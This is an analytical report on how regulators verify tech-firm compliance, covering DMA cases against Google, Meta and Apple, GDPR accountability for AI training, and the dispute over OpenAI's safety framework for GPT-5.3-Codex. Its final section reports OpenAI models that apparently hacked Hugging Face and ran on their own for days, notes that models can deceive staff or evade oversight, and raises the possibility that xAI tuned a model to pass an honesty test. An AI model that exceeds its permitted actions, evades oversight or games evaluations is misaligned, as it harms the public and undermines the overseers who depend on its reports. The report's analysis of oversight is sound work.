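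Better data would still not settle whether a company complies. One indicator Apple has proposed is the number of people who install rival app stores. A low number could mean that Apple's terms discourage these stores or that most users are content with Apple's own. De Streel and colleagues accept this point and say no particular outcome would prove effective compliance. The Commission therefore has to judge the gatekeeper's design itself, as it does in its case against Google.

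### The Google search case

Article 6(5) of the DMA prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services offered by others. This matters for Google because its search page shows Google's own services alongside links to other websites. Someone searching for a hotel, for instance, may see a Google unit with a map, prices and a calendar for choosing dates, while a competing comparison site appears as an ordinary result.

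Google's first compliance report, of 7 March 2024, described several changes to this page. The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2024), the decision that opened the proceedings, lists six. Comparison sites could opt in to larger, more detailed search results if they gave Google data. Google added a separate unit that linked to comparison sites, and let comparison shopping services place product ads that led to their own websites. It also introduced tabs for filtering results, buttons for adding search terms, and preview pages that listed comparison services with prices and reviews.

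The Commission opened proceedings on 25 March, less than three weeks after receiving the report. It investigated whether these measures complied with Article 6(5) and whether some of them undermined compliance.

The investigation relied on much more than the report. The European Commission's final decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), records four requests for information between May and August 2024. Google answered them in stages, with its last response on 9 September. The Commission and Google also met ten times between April 2024 and July 2025, according to the trade publication PPC Land, which describes the full 153-page decision.

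Google did not change its formal position during this time. In its second report, of 6 March 2025, Google maintained that its March 2024 measures complied and confirmed that it had not altered them. Thirteen days later, the Commission sent Google its preliminary finding that the measures did not comply. The Commission said Google could address this by removing the features that went beyond those of a search engine or by giving similar services the same prominence. Google's third report, in March 2026, again recorded no changes. On 23 July 2026, the Commission found that Google had been in breach since the obligation began to apply to it, about 28 months earlier.

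#### The three-part test

The Commission asked whether Google displayed a service of its own, distinct from the search engine, in or alongside the search results. It then asked whether other companies offered similar services that also appeared there, and whether Google treated its own more favourably. It found that nine Google services, including those for shopping, flights, hotels, sports results and games, met all three conditions.

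The Commission applied the test to the games unit, which lets a person who searches for "play solitaire" start playing on the results page. The Commission treated the game as a separate service because Google wrote it rather than finding it by searching websites. Google gave its own games more prominence than similar ones from other companies.

For travel and shopping, Google's service became distinct once users could filter and compare offers on the page in order to buy something. The Commission measured prominence by how often a service appeared, how much information it showed, what visual features it had, and what users could do with it. Google's products had a preview page with prices, ratings and shipping costs, and a dedicated tab at the top of the page, which no individual competitor had. The changes of March 2024 improved how comparison sites were displayed but did not make their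 displays equal to Google's.

The Commission also rejected the idea that Google could offer equal prominence only to companies that became its business partners. A comparison site that has to supply Google's own unit to be seen there becomes a supplier to its competitor.

#### Google's counter-arguments

Google's main defence relied on the DMA's definition of a search engine, under which results can be information in any format, including direct answers. Google argued that a box of flight prices is therefore a search result. It added that search engines may use licensed data and direct feeds as well as websites, since crawling the web misses some information. The Commission agreed that results can take any format, but it looked at what each unit allowed people to do.

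Google also argued that a service is separate from search only if people use it for a different purpose, which would require evidence of how they behave. It wanted to count a competitor's service as similar only if users saw the two as alternatives. The Commission rejected both arguments. It compared the services' functions and tasks instead of asking, as competition authorities often do, whether consumers would see one as a replacement for the other.

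Finally, Google objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to competitors, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that compliance with the Act does not depend on a practice's effects on competition, and that it had no duty to investigate harm when deciding how serious the breach was. It added that being shown less prominently can in itself be bad for a company.

These answers make verification much easier. If the Commission had to prove harm or study how people use each service, it would need years of data, much of which Google controls. Under the Commission's reading of the Act, it can reach a conclusion largely by examining the search page and how Google assembles it. But it might prohibit a design that people like and that hurts nobody. Kent Walker makes roughly this complaint on Google's behalf in *Our statement on the European Commission's Search & Play Digital Markets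 Act (DMA) decision*, writing that Google is having to remove real-time features that Europeans love, such as instant prices for hotels and flights.

The method also depends on the kind of obligation. Anyone can open a search page and see which service comes first, but a regulator cannot check so directly whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

#### What the annual reports left out

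Google's three reports show no sign of activity on this obligation, although Google says it submitted more than 40 proposed solutions for it. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes that Google had begun testing changes to its free shopping, hotel and flight results, and calls them "substantial progress towards compliance". The €890 million also covers a second decision, about Google's app store.

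None of this prevented a finding of non-compliance, because the Commission was judging the measures in force and not Google's proposals. But it meant competitors had to rely on the Commission, Google or the press to learn how the negotiations were going.

Google's parent company, Alphabet (2025), objected in its response to a Commission consultation that companies under investigation could not see the full file, because only their lawyers could examine it, under restrictive conditions. The Commission answered in its decision that it had given Google's advisers non-confidential versions of every document it relied on, and then about two weeks of access to a data room.

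### After a finding, the firm designs the remedy

The decision gave Google 60 days to end the breach and explain how it would do so. Google could choose any solution, from giving competitors the same prominence as its own services to removing that prominence altogether. The decision therefore allowed, but did not require, the loss of features that Walker describes.

Google's choice affects different companies in different ways. On the day of the decision, rail, airline and hospitality groups warned in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) that Google's proposals could favour online intermediaries over the businesses that run the trains, flights and hotels. For example, if Google gave a booking website more space, a hotel's own website might become harder to find, and both businesses could say they wanted fair treatment.

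The remedy may also leave out newer products. The decision does not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's search results, or AI Mode, its conversational search. The Commission is still discussing with Google how to apply the same principles to them. The Initiative for Neutral Search, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The High Stakes Behind the EU's €890M Google DMA Fine*, wants the ban to include both and calls for "structural, lasting change".

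The Commission's first two findings of non-compliance, against Meta and Apple in April 2025, show what can happen after such a decision.

#### Meta's advertising choices

Meta had let users of Facebook and Instagram either pay for a version without ads or use a free version with personalised ads, for which they had to let Meta combine their personal data from different services. The Commission found that this did not let people consent freely. It said that Meta should offer a less personalised but equivalent alternative, present it neutrally, and not charge for it if the personalised version was free. Ads in this alternative could not use personal data that required specific consent.

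According to Meta's March 2026 report, the company kept the original choice and added a second one. Users first choose between accepting ads and paying €5.99 or €7.99 a month, depending on their device. Those who accept ads then choose how personalised the ads will be, which Meta compares to using a "dimmer switch".

Users now have a free option that relies on less of their data, which is an improvement, but they reach it only after going through the choice that the Commission criticised. Wolters Kluwer argues that the new design hardly addresses the decision's main concerns, which were the imbalance of power between Meta and its users and the detriment to people who refuse consent. Whether the option is "neutral" and "equivalent" depends on details that Meta wrote, such as the wording of the screens.

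#### Apple's fees

The decision against Apple concerned steering, which means telling app users about offers outside the App Store and directing them there. The Commission said Apple could charge developers a fee for helping them first acquire a customer, but the fee had to relate only to that acquisition and reflect its value. Apple could not add other fees for services linked to acquiring customers.

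Apple responded in June 2025 with a new set of fees. When a user followed a link from an app and bought something, the developer could owe three commissions:

- 2% for the initial acquisition, if the purchase came within six months of the user's first download
- 5% or 13% for store services, depending on the level of service, if the purchase came within 12 months of any installation, reinstallation or update
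- 5% for Apple's technology

A developer that chose the higher level of service would pay Apple €2 on a €10 purchase by a new user. The store services fee could continue indefinitely if the user kept updating the app, because each update restarted the 12-month period. Apple could argue that the second and third fees were for something other than acquiring customers. Wolters Kluwer considered the arrangement contrary to the Commission's principles and noted that Google had begun to charge similar fees.

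Apple replaced these terms more than a year later. On 18 August 2026, Apple (2026) said that its new terms resolved its disagreements with the Commission over business terms and alternative distribution. From 1 October, one set of terms applies to every developer that distributes apps in the EU. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) reports that Apple is dropping the acquisition and store services fees, and will charge 15% when an App Store app links users to an outside offer. A developer would now pay €1.50 on the same €10 purchase, which is less than under the higher level of service but more than the €1.20 it would have paid for a new user on the lower level.

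Apple is also dropping a separate fee of €0.50 per installation, which developers could owe even if their users bought nothing. Instead, developers will pay 5% of digital sales from apps distributed outside the App Store. The head of Aptoide, a rival app store, called the announcement one of the most significant changes to Apple's distribution model since the DMA began. The Commission welcomed it and said it would monitor how Apple implements the terms, but this was not a finding that they comply.

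Sixteen months passed between the Commission's decision and this announcement, and Apple proposed the fees each time. Xinhua observes that Apple added new terms with each adjustment that helped it keep its market position. The Commission influenced the result, since Apple gave up fees it had defended for more than a year. But the Commission had to keep rejecting or questioning Apple's designs until Apple offered a better one.

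On interoperability, by contrast, Wolters Kluwer found that Apple had fundamentally reworked its approach to follow measures the Commission itself had specified.

### The Commission's own assessment

In its April 2026 review, the Commission concluded that the DMA was "fit for purpose" and did not need amending. It pointed to increased use of alternative browsers, new app stores, and messaging services that can now exchange messages with WhatsApp. More than 40 companies had adopted new tools for transferring users' data. Many users had also refused to let gatekeepers combine their personal data.

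The review gives dialogue much of the credit, and some cases support this. The Commission closed one investigation of Apple without finding non-compliance after Apple made it easier for users to choose their browser and change other default apps. Google later announced a central setting for changing the default search engine on Android. A solution the Commission accepts from one gatekeeper can thus become a model for another, just as Apple's fees did.

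The Commission also admitted that some gatekeepers had adopted approaches that "may delay or limit effective implementation", and that the Act had not reached its full potential. But it was assessing a law that it enforces itself, and it relied largely on examples of new products and features. These examples show that gatekeepers changed their conduct, but not how much consumers gained or how much would have changed without the Act. De Streel and colleagues had warned shortly beforehand that public evidence of the DMA's impact was very limited, and that both supporters and opponents were making claims that outsiders could not verify. They did not expect a proper evaluation before the next review, due by 2029.

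They also want the Commission to say more clearly when a gatekeeper has done enough. According to Wolters Kluwer, gatekeepers currently discuss substantial business decisions with the Commission and wait for its informal agreement. This limits their ability to define compliance alone, but it leaves competitors unsure what the two sides have agreed. The arrangement also may not last, because a gatekeeper could return to a narrower reading of an obligation if the EU courts reject the Commission's.

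In the review, the Commission accepted that it could tell outsiders more about this dialogue and the resulting changes. It plans to improve the annual reports gradually, and may change some templates and introduce a framework for measuring the Act's impact. It did not commit to the uniform indicators that de Streel and colleagues recommend, which would let outsiders compare how two gatekeepers carry out the same obligation.

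## Records and risk assessments under the GDPR

A firm that uses personal data usually keeps its proof of compliance in its own files until an authority asks for it, whereas a gatekeeper reports to the European Commission every year. The GDPR covers almost every organisation in the EU that handles information about people, from village schools to Google, so no regulator could read a yearly report from each.

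### The file a firm must build

The accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires a firm to be able to show that it follows the law's basic principles, such as collecting no more data than it needs. A firm that followed these principles but kept no evidence would still break the law.

Article 24 requires the firm to take measures that suit the risks of its data processing, and to update them when necessary. Article 25 requires it to build data protection into its systems from the design stage, with default settings that use only the data each purpose needs. Neither article prescribes a fixed set of measures.

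Article 30 also requires most firms to keep a record of processing. It lists why the firm uses personal data, whose data it holds and who receives it. Where possible, it also states when the firm will delete the data and how the firm secures it. An authority can use the record to decide where to look, but the record does not explain why the processing is lawful.

That explanation belongs partly in the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 requires before a firm uses data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. In the DPIA, the firm describes its plan, assesses whether the plan is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people, and sets out its safeguards. If the firm has a data protection officer, an adviser it may not instruct on how to do the job, it must ask for that officer's advice. The firm does not have to publish the DPIA or routinely send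 it to anyone.

If the DPIA shows that a high risk would remain despite the safeguards, Article 36 requires the firm to consult the authority before it starts processing the data. The authority has eight weeks, or up to 14 for a complex case, to give written advice if it thinks the plan would break the law, and it can also forbid the plan. This resembles the advance approval that Braithwaite wanted for firm-written rules, but here the firm's own assessment determines whether the authority hears about the plan.

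Suppose an insurer wants to use an AI system to flag fraudulent claims. If it rates the remaining risk of false accusations as high, it must consult the authority, wait for a response, and perhaps drop the project. If it rates the same risk as moderate, it can start at once. An authority that later disagrees with the rating can penalise the insurer for failing to consult, but the authority first has to find out about the system.

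### Who has to prove compliance

Article 58 lets authorities audit a firm, enter its premises to examine its equipment, and order it to hand over any information they need. An authority can therefore compare the firm's records with what its computers do. If it finds a breach, it can order changes, ban the use of the data or impose a fine.

The EU's Court of Justice decided in December 2023 who has to prove that a firm's security was good enough. In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (case C-340/21), hackers had broken into Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on more than six million people had appeared online. One of them feared misuse of the data and sued for about €510. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because the claimant had not shown that the agency's security was inadequate.

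The Court of Justice held that, under the accountability principle, the agency had to prove its security was appropriate. The claimant had no way of knowing how the agency protected its systems, so requiring claimants to prove that security was inadequate would have made most such claims hopeless.

The agency did not automatically lose, because a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the Court told national judges to examine the substance of the measures and whether they suited the risks, not just how the organisation had intended to comply. It added that an expert's report is not always necessary or sufficient as proof.

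The ruling concerned a claim for compensation after a security breach, but the accountability principle covers all the GDPR's basic principles. Under SB 53, by contrast, California's attorney general would have to show that a developer had departed from its framework.

### What an AI developer has to document

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for many large technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In September 2024, it asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, how the GDPR applies to AI models. The EDPB responded in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which advises authorities on how to judge two claims that developers commonly make.

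#### "The model contains no personal data"

A developer has a strong reason to claim that its model is anonymous. If the claim is true, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, even if the developer trained it unlawfully.

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters, that represent patterns in the training data, rather than separate records of people's posts. These numbers can still retain information about individuals, and people have extracted it from some models. The EDPB therefore wants authorities to judge each model separately. The likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of someone obtaining it by asking the model questions, deliberately or by accident. The authority must consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

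A developer might show that its model refused 10,000 requests for private individuals' phone numbers. This would be evidence that its filters work on requests of that kind, but someone with a copy of the model might still be able to recover the numbers by analysing its parameters. An attacker might also be able to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, which is known as membership inference. The EDPB notes that a successful test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covered.

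Ideally, according to the EDPB, an authority should check whether the developer's file includes:

- any DPIA, or the decision that none was necessary
- any advice from the data protection officer
- the measures that the developer took to keep personal data out of each source of training data, and later out of the model
- the attacks it planned for, and its reasons for thinking that the model resists them
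- who tested the model, when, how and how thoroughly, with the results

The EDPB sets no numerical limit for "insignificant" and allows other methods of proof that protect people equally well. The developer therefore still has much freedom to choose its evidence, but the authority decides whether that evidence is good enough. The amount of testing the authority should expect depends on how the model is used. A model that anyone can download needs to resist more kinds of attack than one that only a company's employees can access.

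#### "We have a legitimate interest"

A developer that uses personal data needs one of the legal grounds that the GDPR recognises. Consent is one, but asking everyone whose words appear in a training set is rarely practical, so many developers rely on their "legitimate interests" instead. The EDPB expects them to have assessed and documented three things.

The developer's interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, and building a conversational assistant can qualify. The use of personal data must also be necessary, which it is not if the developer could achieve the same purpose with a model that involves no personal data. People's interests and rights must not outweigh the developer's interest. This depends partly on whether they could reasonably expect this use of their data, which may be doubtful for someone who posted long before chatbots existed.

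A developer can strengthen its case in this balancing test by reducing the effect on people. It might wait between collecting the data and using it, so that people can object, or let anyone opt out without giving a reason. It cannot count measures that the GDPR already requires. The EDPB also wants authorities to consider whether the developer has published the test, since outsiders could then challenge the reasoning.

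#### When the file is too thin

The EDPB says an authority may conclude that a developer has breached the accountability principle if the authority cannot confirm from the developer's documentation that effective steps were taken to make a model anonymous. The authority would not first need to extract anyone's data from the model. Claiming that a model is anonymous does not by itself exempt it from the GDPR.

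The EU's AI Act also requires providers of certain high-risk systems to declare that they comply with data protection law. The EDPB says authorities may take such a declaration into account, but that it may not be conclusive.

If the authority finds that a developer trained a model unlawfully, it can impose a fine or order the developer to delete some of the data. In a serious case, it could order the developer to delete the whole training set or the model itself. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would solve the problem. Deletion would be a much greater loss to most developers than having to rewrite a document, so they have a good reason to keep adequate records from the beginning. Tracing where each piece of data came from is much harder after training.

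### Meta's training on public posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its large language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram. It did not intend to ask for their consent. The DPC identified several problems and raised them with Meta. Meanwhile, noyb, a privacy campaign group, called on authorities in 11 countries to act. In June, Meta announced that it would delay the training at the DPC's request, but called the request disappointing, according to The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024).

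The DPC then asked for the EDPB's opinion, and Meta gave the DPC updated documents in February 2025. After consulting the other authorities, the DPC made recommendations, and its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Meta notified users earlier and more clearly, and gave them an easier objection form that worked inside its apps and throughout Europe. It told people how to keep old posts out of training by making them private. It updated its measures for removing identifying details and filtering the training data and the model's answers. It also revised its DPIA and its assessment of legitimate interests.

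Meta began the training on 27 May 2025, about 11 months after the pause. Besides paperwork, the regulator had obtained a working objection form, which makes it easier for people to stay out of the training data. But Meta kept its central choice to use public posts unless people objected.

#### The follow-up report

The DPC also required Meta to evaluate how well its safeguards worked and to report the results. In May 2025, the DPC expected this evaluation in October. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), however, the evaluation is due only after Meta completes a training run with European data, and outsiders cannot observe when that happens.

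The DPC was stricter with LinkedIn, which planned to start similar training in November 2025. LinkedIn has to report within five months of starting. Meta met a comparable requirement for a facial recognition tool that detects scam advertisements misusing celebrities' faces. It began using the tool in the EU in March 2025 and delivered its report in August.

Even a punctual report would be Meta's assessment of its own safeguards. The DPC could test it with its powers under Article 58.

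#### The German court challenge

A consumer organisation in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia sought an injunction to stop the training. It applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May 2025, and the court refused on 23 May, as heise online's *Urgent decision* reported. Because these were summary proceedings, the court had only 11 days to consider a complicated technical question.

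The judges decided that Meta's interest in developing AI outweighed its users' interests. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Court Says Meta Can Use User Data to Train AI*, they accepted that any less intrusive method would work less well. They also took into account that search engines could already find the posts, and that Meta had taken "effective measures" to reduce the impact, including announcing its plans in its apps.

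Sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, was a harder problem because the GDPR generally prohibits its use. heise online's *Cologne ruling* explains that the court saw no obstacle where users had publicly posted such details about themselves, since they must have known that anyone could read them. But people also post about their friends and relatives. The court thought, though it was not entirely sure, that the prohibition would protect these people only once they asked for their data to be removed. They are unlikely to ask if they do not know about the post.

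The consumer organisation said it still had considerable doubts about whether the training was legal. The decision settled only the request for an injunction, so a full trial could reach a different result.

#### The position now

The DPC says it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for this training, but it has not prohibited that use either. It did open a formal inquiry in 2025 into similar training by the social network X. A Dutch foundation has since brought a collective action against Meta in Germany, according to MLex's *Meta faces German lawsuit over AI data use, manipulative chatbot design* (2026).

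People in the EU can still object. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, describes users who filled in the form and received an email approving their objection. But they cannot see whether Meta leaves their posts out, and Norway's data protection authority warns in Digi.no's *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (2026) that it is almost impossible to be certain. On-screen improvements that the DPC obtained, such as a notice or a form, are easy to verify. Only Meta, or an authority that inspects its systems, can verify the rest.

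### Whether accountability changes what firms do

Before the GDPR took effect, Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan argued in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) that broad duties can work better than precise ones if regulators are active and the public is watching. Managers who cannot tell exactly what the law demands need an expert to tell them, which gives that expert power inside the company. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers in the United States and four European countries. They found the strongest practices in the United States and Germany, where privacy officers tended to have real influence over business decisions. In France and Spain, privacy work tended to consist of meeting detailed formal requirements.

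Ari Waldman interviewed engineers and others who build products, and reported in *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) that privacy officers' ambitions often did not reach the people who wrote the code. In later work, including *Industry Unbound* (2021), he described much of what companies do as symbolic compliance. They write policies, complete impact assessments and train staff, and these activities come to be treated as compliance even if the product still collects as much data as before.

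Waldman drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Employers created equal-opportunity offices and complaint procedures, and courts gradually came to treat these as evidence that an employer did not discriminate. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this deference had increased. Judges were most likely to defer when they had to assess something they could not observe directly. This is worrying for AI because a judge cannot tell by looking at a model whose data it contains.

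Both accounts of privacy rest on interviews, and neither measures how much better or worse users fared. They may also describe different parts of the same company. A privacy officer can persuade senior managers and still have little effect on an engineer with a deadline. The most important factor is probably whether anyone compares the documents with the product. Engineers must take a privacy officer's argument seriously if the officer can tell them that the regulator will ask for a demonstration.

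The DPC sometimes asks a developer to demonstrate its protections. When OpenAI planned to launch ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant, the DPC read the company's DPIA and requested a demonstration of the system's internal workings to see the protections OpenAI had described. The changes that followed mostly concerned what OpenAI told its users. The protections may have been adequate, or a demonstration conducted by the company itself may be unlikely to expose a serious fault.

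The Cologne decision is harder to classify. Edelman's theory would predict that a court with little time would credit Meta for its procedures, and the judges did count the in-app notices as an effective measure. But the notices had a practical use because they told people they could object, and the court also considered other facts, such as that the posts were public. Case C-340/21 gives later courts a reason to look further, since it requires them to examine the substance of a firm's security measures.

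#### Counting assessments

Official statistics measure the quantity of firms' paperwork better than its quality. In 2025 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reviewed Irish supermarkets and convenience stores, including market leaders with a combined share of 66.8%. The companies had completed 215 data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) in three years. The DPC saw this as a sign of "significant engagement", but the number does not show whether any assessment led a company to change or abandon a plan.

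The same review found some poor records. One company had based its record of processing on a British template that did not adequately reflect its operations in Ireland. Others did not provide their records when the DPC first asked for them. The DPC says the review led companies to correct several material deficiencies.

Figures on prior consultation by companies are hard to find. The DPC commented on 77 proposed laws and regulations in 2025, but governments must consult it on those under a separate duty. Without figures for companies, outsiders cannot tell whether high risks rarely remain after a DPIA or companies rarely admit to them.

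Much of the advance review in Ireland seems to happen through less formal contact. The DPC counted 352 supervisory engagements with technology companies in 2025, 200 initiated by the DPC and 152 by the companies. Such contact lets the DPC influence a product before launch without waiting for a company to declare a high risk. As with the Commission's private dialogue with gatekeepers, the public learns about the outcome mainly from short summaries.

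### Proposals to simplify the duties

The European Commission has proposed reducing some of this paperwork. In May 2025 it proposed exempting most organisations with fewer than 750 employees from keeping records of processing, unless their use of data is likely to create a high risk. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a broader set of changes that includes EU-wide lists of the activities that do and do not require a DPIA, and a common template and method for DPIAs. A common method would make companies' assessments easier to compare, but a template can also encourage firms to fill in boxes without thinking about their own product.

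The Digital Omnibus has not yet changed the GDPR. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The definition matters for verification because a narrower one would give firms more room to decide that the GDPR does not apply to them.

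The member states also support a new article stating that developers may use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, notes that developers often do this already, but that its legality has been disputed. noyb's *AI* objects that the article would make such use lawful almost automatically and add no real safeguards. The article refers to people's right to object and to the firm's duties under Article 24, but noyb notes that both would apply anyway.

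If noyb is right, a developer would no longer have to show that its interests outweigh those of the people whose data it uses, and an authority would lose one of its main grounds for rejecting a weak assessment. If courts read the article as only confirming that legitimate interests can be a valid ground, the developer would still have to show that its interests outweigh theirs. The European Parliament is not expected to settle its position before February 2027, and the wording could change in the negotiations that follow.

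## Turning a firm's promises into criteria that can be checked

A data protection authority that rejects a firm's assessment can rely on the GDPR's requirements. Someone checking whether an AI developer followed its safety framework has to rely mainly on the developer's wording, which the developer may interpret differently. In February 2026, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about what one row of a table meant.

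### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas, including cybersecurity. A model reaches the High threshold in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it OpenAI's first model to reach High for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026). However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, reports that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model was High, even though it had passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one test, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with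 eight for its predecessor. Because OpenAI could not rule out that the model was High, it treated the model as High and applied what it considered the matching safeguards.

Critics said that OpenAI lacked the protection the framework requires against misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or evading oversight. OpenAI monitored its employees' use of the model, but not in real time. It acknowledged in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, in which it explains why its protections are sufficient. It argued that the framework did not require this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex because the model lacked "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

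#### The words in dispute

The framework's row on High cybersecurity capability describes the risk in one column and the safeguards in another, and each side relied on a different column.

| Column | Key words | Reading they support |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's: only an autonomous model poses this risk, so only an autonomous model needs the safeguards |
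| Safeguards | "for large-scale internal deployment" | The critics': wide use inside the company is the only condition |

OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" in a note in the system card. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would clarify this in future versions.

OpenAI's reading has some support in the text. The framework describes the safeguards as "risk-specific", so one could reasonably assume that each addresses the risk listed beside it. However, a separate table already lists a misalignment report as the response when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High rating in any area. If OpenAI is right, the cybersecurity row adds little to that rule. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the critics' interpretation of the row in April 2025,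 long before the dispute, but qualified it with "probably".

The framework also lets OpenAI argue in a Safeguards Report that a model is safe because it lacks autonomy. OpenAI could have accepted that the duty applied and made that argument about this model's limited autonomy. It would then have had to write down its evidence, the remaining risk and the limitations of its analysis. OpenAI instead treated autonomy as a condition of the duty, which avoided the need for that report.

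The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. According to the system card, US government testers saw the model make progress on difficult tasks over tens of hours, but it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in one set of tests by Irregular, a security lab. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It assumed the worst about the model's hacking ability because it could not rule it out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy, where it relied on not yet having evidence that the model was dangerous.

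#### The allegation and OpenAI's reply

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). A spokesperson said that substitute tests and internal experts' judgement had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove this, since a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

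Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article presenting the Midas Project's findings.

The critics' reading seems more natural, because the condition in the safeguards column does not include autonomy. Proving a violation would still be difficult. The attorney general would have to persuade a court to prefer that reading to OpenAI's, and then show that the company's internal use was "large-scale", which the table does not define. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might also protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, though it does not cover a failure to follow the framework itself.

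#### What officials have done since

In February, the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The question came up again in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* that the models had apparently operated independently for days, which weakened the argument that OpenAI's models lacked autonomy. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

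The hack also started an argument about the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified suitable safeguards. A model can reach this threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems. Johnston thought the models had probably done so, but accepted that the quoted phrase left OpenAI room to disagree, since the flaws in this attack may not have included the most severe kind. A model can also reach the threshold by carrying out a new kind of attack on a "hardened" target with only a general goal, so the two sides could also argue about how well Hugging Face had defended itself. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

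California opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In mid-November the attorney general sued. The department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general blames the hack on the lack of safeguards.

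The state also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). A court could decide whether the company endangered the public without deciding what OpenAI's framework required in February, so the lawsuit may never settle the original dispute.

On 28 May, OpenAI published a separate document to meet its legal obligations, much as Anthropic had done. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) is now the company's designated framework under SB 53. It reuses the definitions of High and Critical hacking ability as tiers 2 and 3 but attaches no particular safeguard to either. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations and says that it "may" seek outside experts' advice. It also describes most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The disputed row remains in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI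 still uses. The attorney general could argue that both documents bind the company, because OpenAI says that they "together describe" its practices.

#### Why a number may not be enough

More precise wording would have helped in OpenAI's case, but a company can also dispute which models a precise rule covers. Gallagher gives an example from xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, it released a model that scored 71.9%. The company said the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher thinks dishonesty may be even more dangerous in a coding model, because such a model can act as well as talk. A later xAI model scored 49%. This might reflect a real improvement, or xAI might have adjusted the model until it passed.

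The people who apply a threshold inside a company know what the company could lose if they find that a model has crossed it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But an outsider cannot easily tell an honest borderline judgement from a convenient one unless the company has fixed its criteria in advance.

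### Three ways to assess compliance

Homewood and colleagues compare three ways in which an outside reviewer could turn a safety framework into something measurable.

The reviewer could grade each commitment in the framework as written, for example as "compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant". This takes little work, and outsiders can easily match the grades to the company's promises. But the reviewer must decide what each promise means. For GPT-5.3-Codex, one reviewer might have graded OpenAI compliant and another noncompliant on the same facts. A reviewer could also report that the wording was too unclear to grade, which would at least show the company what to rewrite.

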